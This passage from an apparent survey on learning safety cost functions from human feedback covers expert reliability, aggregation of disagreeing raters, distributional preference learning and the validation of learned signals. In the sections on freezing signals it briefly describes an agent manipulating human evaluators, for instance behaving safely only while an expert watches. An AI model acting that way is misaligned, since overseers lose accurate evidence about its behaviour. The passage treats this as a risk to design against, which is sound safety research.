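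One response is to make the agent avoid what the data cover poorly. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, give each recorded trajectory a Beta distribution based on how often people preferred it to others. A trajectory with few comparisons has a wide distribution, and the policy maximises its average value over the worst cases. For example, a short route might be worth 2 or 8, each equally likely, while a long route is almost certainly worth 4. The short route has the higher mean, but the agent takes the long one because the short route is worth only 2 in the worse half of outcomes. Xu and colleagues report better worst-case results than their baselines in mazes and robot control. However, where people have compared nothing similar, the width of the distribution is itself only a neural network's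 estimate.

ReQueST addresses this more directly by searching for trajectories with the highest predicted reward. The search would find the two quick unsafe routes, and a person could label them before any robot took one. This works only if the learned model represents those routes correctly.

Li and colleagues tested freezing most directly by comparing PbCRL with a frozen cost function to PbCRL with updates. The updates lowered the true cost from just above the threshold to just below it in both Goal and Push. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, the difference in Goal is about four times its standard error and is probably real, but the difference in Push could easily be chance.

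The frozen signal also did better than a comparison with the thresholds alone suggests. Even an agent trained on the true costs exceeded the threshold by 0.70 in Goal and 1.17 in Push, and using the frozen signal added only 2.0 and 1.3 to those excesses. But the frozen signal had unusually good data, because the answers it learned from were about trajectories from an agent that had already trained on the true costs. Those trajectories showed the kind of places a good policy would go. A designer without such an agent should expect a frozen signal to do worse.

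Two tasks with a simulated evaluator can show that updating the safety signal during training sometimes helps, but they can't show whether it is worth the risk. The evaluator is a script that the agent can't manipulate, so the comparison includes the benefits of updating but leaves out the main danger, which is that an agent could learn to manipulate a human evaluator.

### Combining the two views

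PbCRL is already a compromise, since it collects most of its answers before the policy trains and only a few during training. This reduces how much the agent's behaviour can affect the signal. However, the late answers correct the signal in the states the new policy reaches, so they have a disproportionate influence.

Another design would freeze one version of the signal at a time. The policy trains on version 1 without new expert feedback. Experts then judge recordings of the new policy along with hypothetical trajectories like ReQueST's, other people review the changes to the signal, and the policy trains again on version 2. The agent can't gain within a training run by influencing the experts, and people can inspect each version before it is used. However, a mistake in version 1 lasts until the end of the run, so the early runs would have to take place in a simulator or behind a filter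 that blocks dangerous actions.

Designers who need experts to answer during training can take some choices away from the agent. If they choose between experts A and B at random and require an answer before every delivery, the robot can no longer pick the lenient expert or avoid asking. But the robot can still behave differently when an expert is watching. If it crosses the landing slowly whenever B is watching and quickly at other times, B may start to call the landing safe.

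## How well experts can report what is safe, and what to do when they disagree

Every method that learns from experts depends on the quality of their answers, but many of the tests used a program in place of the expert. For RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method of learning from labelled segments, the evaluator was a script that used the true cost function. PbCRL, Li and colleagues' method of learning from comparisons, assumes feedback without errors, and its feedback also came from a script. These tests show what the methods can do with correct answers, but real experts may misread a clip, get tired, or apply different standards.

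Some studies of safety feedback did use people:

| Study | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Blocked dangerous actions in Atari games |
| Cosner and colleagues | A user | Compared and labelled a robot's walks |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Contractors | Explored an arena, and one of them rated clips |
| Poletti and colleagues | 100 volunteers | Said when they would stop an agent in a video |
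| Xie and colleagues | 15 students | Corrected simulated and real robots |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Users of a driving simulator | Compared clips and gave reasons |
| Gong and colleagues | People in a small test | Gave feedback on two driving tasks |

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students with driving licences took over from an agent when its predicted path looked unsafe. They first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Their instructions also told them to take over if the path was illegal or just not what they wanted, so an intervention could reflect a preference rather than a concern about safety.

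Most of these studies measured how well the trained agent behaved, which depends on the method as well as on the answers. Evidence about how reliable such answers are comes mostly from other research, much of it on language models and images.

### Asking the same expert again

Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether people have a stable view before combining their answers. Converse (1964) found that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with the answers they had given months earlier. Other people do have relevant concerns but form a view on the spot, so the wording of a question can change their answer. For example, people make different choices when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", although the two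 mean the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two datasets of people's ratings for language models. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters therefore leaned in one direction, so collecting more answers from people like them would not cancel out the error. These shifts don't prove that the remaining raters were right, since some of the others may have changed their minds because the case was hard.

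A designer can check whether an expert's answers are consistent by repeating some clips in a later session, rewording a question without changing its meaning, or swapping the order of two clips. If the answers vary widely even on easy cases, the designer should give them less weight. If they change with the wording, the designer should improve the question. But these checks can't detect an expert who consistently interprets the question differently than the designer intended. One expert may take "safe" to mean that the robot won't get damaged, while another thinks only of people nearby. Both would pass the checks, so the designer would have to ask them what they meant.

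An expert's answers also depend on whether they are asked for a number, a label or a comparison. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. A program that collects both ratings and comparisons could therefore receive contradictory evidence from one honest expert.

Numerical ratings can show how much worse one option is than another, but experts have to agree on what the numbers mean. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two raters scored a system's responses from 0 to 3 on safety and four other qualities, after rating 36 practice items and discussing the rubric. They still needed to make a joint decision on 100 of the 528 items in the main study (19%), because their scores were too far apart or they recommended different actions. Rating independently and then discussing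 the differences is sensible, as long as the program also keeps the original scores, since the agreed score doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

Experts who assign categories can agree quite well. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a set of generated images with five expert ratings each. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave an image the same rating. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), three researchers labelled planned driving routes with an overlap of 79% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71.

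Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters when danger is rare. Suppose two experts each call 90% of states safe. If they did this at random, they would still agree on 82% of states (0.9² + 0.1²). With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so an impressive 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

These studies used different people, materials and measures, so they don't show which form of question is the most reliable. To find out, a study would need to ask the same experts about the same clips twice in each of the three forms.

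### What a comparison expresses

When an expert prefers one clip to another, the usual assumption is that the preferred clip has a higher partial return, meaning the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge decisions instead. Their measure is regret, the amount by which the behaviour in the clip fell short of the best possible behaviour. When the environment has no randomness, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

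$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest return still achievable from a state.

In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, just before the crash. Another car starts out close to crashing but ends up with only a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −50, the first car has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial return model gives the first car a 73% chance of being preferred. But the first car has a regret of 50, because it started out safe and can no longer avoid the crash. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best it could do. The regret model therefore gives the second car almost a 100% chance of being preferred, and most readers probably do prefer it.

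Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online, who learned a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. After the participants had played it themselves, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The analysis covered 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret is the better description, but a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 57%. (Part of the loss was unavoidable, since people could also answer that two clips were equally good.)

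Learning rewards that led to good policies also took fewer answers with the regret model than with the partial return model. With a lot of data, both models produced nearly optimal policies, though Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial return model.

This matters for a learned cost function because PbCRL, like most work on comparisons, adds up the costs within a trajectory. If experts answer according to regret, the program will assign a cost to the first car before anything has happened and none to the second car's scrape. The resulting scores may still favour good driving, but they no longer reflect the number of scrapes and crashes, so a threshold such as 20 collisions loses its meaning. RLSF has a similar problem with labels. It treats a segment as unsafe if it contains an unsafe state, but an expert who looks ahead will call the first car unsafe even if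 no state in the clip is unsafe.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Designers can therefore avoid much of the ambiguity by showing complete runs from the same starting state, although these take longer to watch. Designers can also ask directly about the outcome or the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer both questions and that training or the interface can influence which one they answer.

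### How skilled the expert thinks the agent is

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, but the agent may never behave that well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver but worse for a poor one.

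Suppose the short road by the cliff saves time worth 2 and a fall carries a penalty of 100. An expert who imagines a driver with a 0.5% chance of falling values the short road at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the agent's actual chance of falling is 10%, the value is 2 − 10 = −8. The expert's answer is correct for the driver they imagined, but an agent that learns from it will take the short road despite its own much higher risk of falling.

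In their model of comparisons, Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the policy that the expert believes the agent will follow. In a study, they gave people different impressions of an agent's abilities, and this had a statistically significant effect on people's preferences. In simulations, it was often better for the labeller to assume an imperfect agent than a perfect one.

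Labels can therefore become outdated even if neither the building nor the experts' standards change. An expert may call the landing unsafe when the robot is clumsy, then call it safe a month later because the robot has improved. A program that combines the two labels will treat them as contradictory. Recording the agent's version with each label would avoid this. Telling experts how often the agent makes mistakes would help them picture the version they are judging.

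It is less clear what level of skill experts should imagine the agent has. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best policy after training on the resulting answers, though they don't propose calculating it. That standard leaves out accidents during training, so for a robot learning in a real building, experts also have to consider what it can currently do.

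### What a clip leaves out

Experts may also miss a danger because the display doesn't show it clearly. In the study of driving routes, annotators from outside the research team were less consistent than the researchers. They had trouble working out from a path drawn on the screen how the car would move, which made threats harder to anticipate. The researchers' agreement may therefore depend on knowledge that other people don't have. It could also reflect a shared view of what counts as dangerous, since the researchers all worked on the same project.

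Clip length matters too. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which tested a method of learning from people's ratings, used clips of 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour. But much longer clips tend to make learning harder, because each rating covers more behaviour. In RLSF, for instance, harmless steps in an unsafe segment can end up with a high cost. Experts could watch a long clip and then mark when the behaviour became unsafe.

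People may also judge how a movement looks instead of what it achieves. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which five volunteers compared robot movements and could see each one's total reward. In some comparisons, most still preferred the movement with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The task wasn't about safety, but people might similarly judge a robot safer than it is because it moves smoothly along the edge of a staircase.

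Adding more experts doesn't solve these problems. If nine experts each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the camera angle hides a cable from all nine, they will all call the floor safe. It is better to let experts choose between camera views, see the agent's predicted path, and say when they can't tell. Knox and colleagues offered that last option and discarded those answers, but in a safety study they would be useful for choosing which clips to show again.

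Rare events are harder to judge, because a clip shows only what happened that time. If a robot falls from a ledge on 1% of its visits, an expert who watches 20 visits has an 82% chance of seeing no fall. Even if the expert sees every possible outcome, comparing outcomes doesn't show whether a risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one loses 10 half the time and wins some amount otherwise. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 and not if it is 9, but in both cases people will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

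Asking people to judge the decision avoids this problem only if they estimate the probabilities well. Knox and colleagues' human study doesn't show whether they do, because its delivery game had no chance events. It is reasonable to ask experts how bad a fall would be, which they can judge from a single clip, and to use simulations or records to estimate how often the robot falls.

Researchers have taken precautions against fatigue more often than they have measured it. *CRED* (2026) limited its user study to three methods to avoid tiring participants. Each participant made only six comparisons per task, whereas RLSF needed millions of labels from its script in one task. These experiments don't show how a person's standards would change over even a few thousand labels. Showing some clips at both the start and the end of a session would be an easy way to find out.

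### Disagreement as hidden context

Even careful experts who understand the question can want different things. A program that pools their comparisons usually doesn't know who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't available to the model that learns from them. Examples include an expert's identity, a passing mistake, a belief about the agent's skill, and whether the expert was thinking about safety or speed.

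Suppose 100 experts compare a fast manoeuvre with an ordinary one, which they all value at 0. Sixty experts value the fast one at +1 because it saves time. The other 40 value it at −10 because they consider it dangerous. The comparisons favour the fast manoeuvre by 60 to 40, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = +0.41$$

but its average value is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -3.4$$

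The comparisons would be the same if the minority valued it at −1,000. Each expert can only choose one manoeuvre or the other, so a choice made for mild convenience counts as much as one made from fear of death. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average values from such comparisons, however many it has.

They also prove what the Bradley-Terry model does instead. With unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, it ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

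$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$. The Borda count is an option's average share of the vote against all the options. (Comparing an option with itself counts as a tie and doesn't affect the order.)

This makes the result depend on which other options the experts see. Suppose the program adds clips of the ordinary manoeuvre with a pointless stop. Everyone prefers the ordinary manoeuvre without the stop, and the 40 cautious experts prefer even the version with the stop to the fast manoeuvre. The fast manoeuvre still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it averages 0.6. The ordinary one wins 40% against the fast one and 100% against the one with the stop, so it averages 0.7 and now ranks first, although no expert's preferences have changed. When the clips come from the agent's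 behaviour, what the agent tends to do can therefore affect the vote.

The Borda count also gives experts a reason to lie. Suppose the 40 experts only slightly dislike the fast manoeuvre and think the pointless stop is worse. If they answer honestly, the fast manoeuvre wins with an average of 0.8, against 0.7 for the ordinary manoeuvre. If they pretend to prefer the stop, the fast manoeuvre's average falls to 0.6 and the ordinary manoeuvre wins. The program can't distinguish experts who exaggerate from experts who are really afraid. The danger is greater when experts have a stake in the result, as when a company's own engineers help to decide how cautious its cars must be.

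Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, comparisons will normally rank the options in the same order as their average values. Ordinary carelessness can produce such errors, but disagreement about safety usually doesn't, because experts disagree mostly about the risky options.

### Learning a distribution of scores

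Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each option has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents differences between people or situations. Unlike the uncertainty of a Beta distribution built from labels, it doesn't shrink to zero as more data come in.

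If the ordinary manoeuvre has a score of exactly 0, a vote of 60 to 40 means that the fast one has a mean of $0.25\sigma$. This is positive, so this method doesn't recover the true average of −3.4 either. But the 5% quantile is $0.25\sigma - 1.64\sigma = -1.39\sigma$, which is negative for any spread, so an agent that chooses by this quantile will avoid the fast manoeuvre.

The program would also avoid a harmless option that divided people 60 to 40 as a matter of taste, because the comparisons would look the same. With only two options, it couldn't determine which one people disagreed about. It needs comparisons with other options to attribute the spread to the fast manoeuvre.

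Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the program didn't know which were which. They then checked how often each scoring model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

| Training data and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
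|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary scores | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary scores | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1% quantile of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a fixed set of possible scores instead of a normal distribution. The improvement comes entirely from using the low quantile, since the average did worse than ordinary scores. With normal distributions, the quantile reduced the rate less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. The experiment tested the scoring models, not chatbots trained on them, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbot behaviour.

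The method also signals hidden context. With normal distributions, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the two datasets, the figure fell to 53%. If it fell similarly after a new group of experts joined a safety panel, that would be a good reason to find out what the new group sees differently.

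### Safe skills from a crowd with different goals

Experts who disagree about what an agent should do may still agree about what it must avoid. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the shared part. They write each person's reward as

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where $z$ is the person's hidden goal and $r_{\text{share}}$ is a large penalty $-K$ for unsafe actions and 0 otherwise. For example, some people want the robot to go to the kitchen and others to the office, but all of them want it to stay away from the stairs.

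One approach is to fit a single reward function to everyone's comparisons and add it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown prove that this function will rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones if $K$ is large enough. But it also rewards the goals of whoever gave the most answers. If those people wanted the robot in the kitchen, it may keep drifting there even when it has a delivery for the office. The result depends heavily on how much weight the designer gives the learned reward.

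Their own method combines behaviours instead of rewards, in three steps:

- A neural network reads sets of 16 comparisons, each from one person, and summarises what that person wants in a short code.
- The program learns a policy, or skill, for each code, such as going to the kitchen or going to the office. Each skill should avoid the stairs, because everyone's answers did.
- For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step. It trains only on the reward for that task and can't change the skills.

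Lin and Brown tested two versions in six simulated environments, including reaching targets, circling and running under a speed limit. One version learns rewards before it learns skills, and the other learns skills directly from comparisons. The averages below put the return of an agent that knows the true safety reward at 1, and the safety cost of an agent that ignores safety at 1:

| Method | Return | Safety cost |
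|---|---|---|
| Knows the true safety reward | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus the crowd's learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned through rewards | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed almost all the unsafe behaviour with a modest loss of return. They did less well in the reaching task, where skills learned through rewards had a cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the simple combination. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the average return and cost of both versions changed by no more than 0.02. The simple combination's return, averaged over a range of weights, fell by 0.14, and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45.

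The proof requires the penalty for an unsafe step to be more than twice the number of steps multiplied by the largest personal reward for one step. With the experiments' penalty of 10 and clips of 64 steps, personal rewards would have to stay below 0.08 per step. Personal rewards were apparently much larger in the task with a simulated cheetah, where returns were around 2,500. The method can evidently work outside the conditions of the proof, but then there is no guarantee that personal goals never outweigh safety.

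The simulated people also agreed about safety by design. A formula generated every comparison, and each person had the same list of unsafe states and actions. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, safety got worse but the return hardly changed, so an engineer watching the return wouldn't notice that the experts' answers had become unreliable.

If people share a cost function but tolerate different amounts of cost, they all object only when the cost exceeds the most permissive limit. For example, if three experts would accept up to 0, 5 and 20 collisions, two object to 10 collisions, but all three object only to more than 20. Switching between skills can break even the most permissive limit. In an example from Lin and Brown, two skills each incur a cost of 1, one in the first step and the other in the second, so an agent that switches from one to the other can incur a cost of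 2.

### How safety ratings differ between groups

Data from real raters don't support the assumption that everyone shares one standard, at least for AI-generated content. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated having only raters from one demographic group judge generated images, by repeatedly drawing five ratings from that group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panels marked as safe. Generation Z raters also caught more bias than Millennial or Generation X raters.

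Small panels are unreliable even without such differences. If 40% of a population considers a state unsafe, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of a majority calling it unsafe. If the panel is drawn at random from a group in which 70% consider the state unsafe, the chance is 84%, so the verdict depends largely on who recruited the panel.

The wording of the question can also change how much groups disagree. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave images higher average harm scores than men, both for harm to themselves and to others. But the gap between the two scores was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for non-White annotators than for White ones, so the amount of disagreement between groups depended on which harm the question asked about.

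However, demographic groups are a crude way to predict a person's standard. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that culture matters even in general safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement, but it also cites earlier findings that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, though they are harder to collect. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted rules to the verdicts of different groups. In one case, Millennials considered it unsafe for a chatbot to respond to a claim that the Earth is flat by kindly changing the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept this. But many rules that seemed unique to one group led to the same verdicts that other groups reached by different rules.

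Trained experts may disagree less than ordinary raters. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* found little cohesion between demographic groups of ordinary raters, in contrast to the experts. But the experts followed guidelines, so they may have agreed partly because they were applying the same rules. All these studies are also about text and images. People may agree more about falling down stairs than about offensive pictures, but they could easily differ over how close to a child a robot should drive.

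### Averaging, caution or several standards

Averaging is reasonable when experts share a standard and make independent mistakes, but much less suitable when their standards differ. If votes are averaged, the fast manoeuvre is approved despite 40 serious objections. Averaging the values experts assign to it would lead to rejection, but people give such numbers inconsistently and can exaggerate them. One expert can then outweigh all the others. If 99 experts value a manoeuvre at +1 and one writes −1,000, the average is about −9.

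Averaging experts' safety preference distributions can even lead to a dangerous choice that no expert approved. Suppose a cable lies across the middle of three cells, and one expert puts all the weight on the left cell while another puts it all on the right. The average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same target that led the parking robot in the earlier example to choose the cell with the cable.

Following the most cautious expert avoids overruling someone who has seen a real danger, but it also prohibits every state that any expert wrongly labels unsafe. If ten experts each independently mislabel 5% of safe states as unsafe, at least one of them will object to about 40% of the safe states, and a large enough panel would leave the agent unable to move. A better rule is to treat a single objection as a reason to look again. The designer shows the objector the clip again from another angle, states how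 skilled the agent is, and asks for the reason. If the objection remains and the possible harm is serious or irreversible, it should normally prevail, since a mistaken objection usually just makes the agent take a longer route.

Keeping several standards preserves more information than merging them into one. Constrained reinforcement learning allows this because each standard can have its own cost function and threshold. An expert who worries about falls can then set a strict limit on them without sharing a scale with one who worries about blocked fire exits. If no policy meets all the limits, the conflict becomes visible and someone has to resolve it openly. The drawback is that experts must give more answers, because each standard needs enough labels of its own. Grouping experts by their answers, as Lin and Brown's network does with goals, would reduce that number, but it might merge a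 small group with an unusual and important concern into a larger one.

Using several safety standards is most useful when different people bear the risk in different places. A hospital could apply its patients' limits in the corridors patients use and the maintenance staff's limits in the basement. That would be safer than one average limit for the whole building, and less restrictive than the strictest limit everywhere.

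## How a learned safety signal can be checked

In a simulator, the designer usually knows the true safety signal for every step and can compare the learned signal with it. Outside the simulator, nobody has the true signal, so designers have to rely on how the learned signal works for another agent, expert labels that were not used to train it, and how the trained agent behaves. These tests are closer to real use, but they take more of the experts' time and give less precise results.

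### Comparison with a known cost

Li and colleagues compared learned and true costs as distributions. They took the total costs of a set of trajectories under each cost function and measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of totals, so mass here moves along a scale of costs instead of between states. They also recorded how far each trained policy's true cost ended up from the threshold:

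| Task | Measure | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Wasserstein distance | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| | Gap to the threshold | 1.5 below | 6.9 above | 11.8 below |
| Push | Wasserstein distance | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| | Gap to the threshold | 0.1 below | 6.8 above | 14.9 below |
| Button | Wasserstein distance | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |
| | Gap to the threshold | 2.5 below | 10.8 above | 35.7 below |

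In every task, the method whose learned cost distribution was closer to the true one also had the smaller gap between its agent's cost and the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that PbCRL met the true constraint because it matched the true distribution of costs. But they don't report whether each agent was above or below the limit, which makes RLSF's excessive caution look worse than the plain Bradley-Terry agent's breach. PbCRL's gap of 0.1 in Push is also partly luck, since even the agent trained on the true costs missed the limit by 1.17.

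The driving results weaken the conclusion further. In the task with a blocked road, the distances were almost the same (5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for plain Bradley-Terry), but PbCRL's agent stayed within the threshold while the plain Bradley-Terry agent exceeded it.

The distance can mislead partly because it ignores which total belongs to which trajectory. Suppose four trajectories have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90, and learned costs of 90, 15, 10 and 5. The two distributions are identical, so the distance is zero, but the learned cost function ranks the trajectories in reverse order. The distance also depends on how one puts a learned cost with a threshold of 0 on the same scale as a true cost with a threshold of 20.

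The distance is more useful for showing how quickly a signal gets worse when the expert makes mistakes. Li and colleagues added errors to the comparisons in Goal:

| Wrong answers | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

When 10% of the answers were wrong, PbCRL's distance more than doubled, and at 30% it had no advantage left. PbCRL may therefore do worse if the script is replaced with people, who make mistakes.

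Chirra and colleagues plotted RLSF's learned cost alongside the true cost. In Point Goal, where the script labelled every step, the two matched closely once there was enough data. In Point Circle, where it labelled whole episodes, the learned cost was slightly too high. Totals can match even when the learned cost is wrong on individual steps, because a missed collision and a harmless step marked unsafe in the same episode cancel out. A simulator also makes it easy to check individual steps and count missed dangers separately from false alarms.

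These tests all show whether a program can recover a rule from answers that follow it, but not whether that rule is the one experts have in mind.

### Reuse on another agent

A cost function may fit the agent that produced the data without capturing what makes a place dangerous. Chirra and colleagues tested for this by learning a cost function from Point, a simple simulated robot, and using it unchanged to train Doggo, a four-legged one. They left information about the robot itself, such as its acceleration, out of the cost function's inputs, so it depended only on what the sensors detected nearby.

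| Task for Doggo | Measure | True cost function | Cost function learned on Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| | Steps that broke the limit | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (threshold 40) | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| | True cost | 40.86 | 37.31 |

With the transferred cost function, Doggo was about as safe as with the true one, but its return was somewhat lower. The two costs in Goal are too close to tell apart, given three seeds and reported spreads of 4.80 and 6.77. Doggo also did very little of the task. Its return with the true costs was 1.45, compared with about 26 for Point, so it may never have found the mistakes in the transferred cost function that a more capable agent would exploit.

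Still, the test is easy to run and needs no new labels, and a failure would be informative. It suits hazards that are the same for every robot, such as obstacles, but not a landing that is safe for a robot with legs and dangerous for one with wheels, because a good cost function should then change with the robot.

### Labels held back from training

When the labels come from real experts, designers usually test the signal by holding back some labels and checking whether it predicts them. They should hold back whole trajectories rather than individual steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a model trained on one can easily predict the label of the next.

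Overall accuracy is a poor summary when danger is rare. If experts call 99% of clips safe, a signal that labels everything safe is 99% accurate. A random sample of 1,000 clips would contain only about ten unsafe ones. If a learned signal detects nine of them, its true detection rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The designer therefore needs a second set of clips with many more unsafe ones to measure detection, and should use the random sample to estimate how common danger is.

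The best version of PbCRL was not the most accurate one either. In Goal, the version with a dead zone of 2 made the agent too cautious, yet its accuracy was 88%, compared with 87% for the version with a dead zone of 1.

If the signal is a probability, the designer can also check its calibration. Of 200 clips that the signal rates as 90% likely to be safe, experts should call about 180 safe. If they call only 140 safe, the signal is overconfident, even if it ranks the clips perfectly. A safety preference distribution needs calibrated scores more than a classifier does, because the scores themselves become the weights.

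How high the accuracy can go depends on the experts. Suppose two independent panels label the same clips, and each panel gives the right answer with probability $a$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 82% implies that $a$ is 0.9. A perfect signal would then match each panel 90% of the time, which is more often than the panels match each other. A signal that matches its own panel 97% of the time on new clips has probably learned to copy that panel, including its mistakes. If the panels tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often, and the designer will overestimate how often they are right.

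### Why a small error can lead to a large regret

A signal can pass all these tests and still produce a dangerous agent. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a test set can't rule this out, because training takes the agent into situations that differ from those in the test set.

A short calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let $e(s)$ be 1 in states where the signal is wrong and 0 elsewhere, and let $\rho_{\text{old}}$ and $\rho_{\text{new}}$ be the visitation distributions of the agent that produced the labelled data and the agent trained on the signal. Then

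$$\sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s)\,e(s) \le \kappa \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\,e(s), \qquad \kappa = \max_s \frac{\rho_{\text{new}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{old}}(s)}$$

Suppose the signal is wrong only about one landing, where the old agent spent 0.1% of its time. The signal is then 99.9% accurate on the old data. If crossing that landing is the quickest way to deliver parcels, the new agent may spend 10% of its time there. In that case, $\kappa$ is 100 and the signal is wrong for 10% of the new agent's steps.

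Regret is the true return lost by using the policy that the learned function favours instead of a better one. With a separate cost function, the damage can be either a breach of the safety limit or a loss of return. The plain Bradley-Terry agent exceeded the limit, while RLSF's agent in Li and colleagues' Goal test stayed well within it but lost most of the return.

Measuring the harm caused by errors in a learned safety signal requires training an agent on the signal and judging its behaviour by the true standard. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result could come from either the signal or the algorithm that trained the policy. In a simulator, training a second agent on the true costs distinguishes between these causes.

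Outside the simulator, experts have to judge the finished agent. The designer needs to freeze the policy, run it from the starting conditions it will face in use, and ask the experts to label randomly chosen episodes. The designer can't reuse labels from earlier rounds for this check, because they describe earlier policies and the program has already fitted the signal to them.

### Comparing cost functions without training an agent

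Some researchers have tried to predict regret directly from two reward functions. Comparing the functions' values state by state doesn't work. Skalse and colleagues point out that doubling every reward can change the values a lot without changing how the function ranks policies. They also note that a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

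STARC distances remove the differences that don't affect the ranking before measuring the rest. In one version, the program first replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, for example one that acts at random. It then divides the result by its overall size and calculates an ordinary distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the distance between the true function and the learned one is $d$, then replacing any policy with one that the learned function rates at least as highly loses at most

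$$U\left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right) d$$

of true return, where $U$ is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always means a large regret for some pair of policies.

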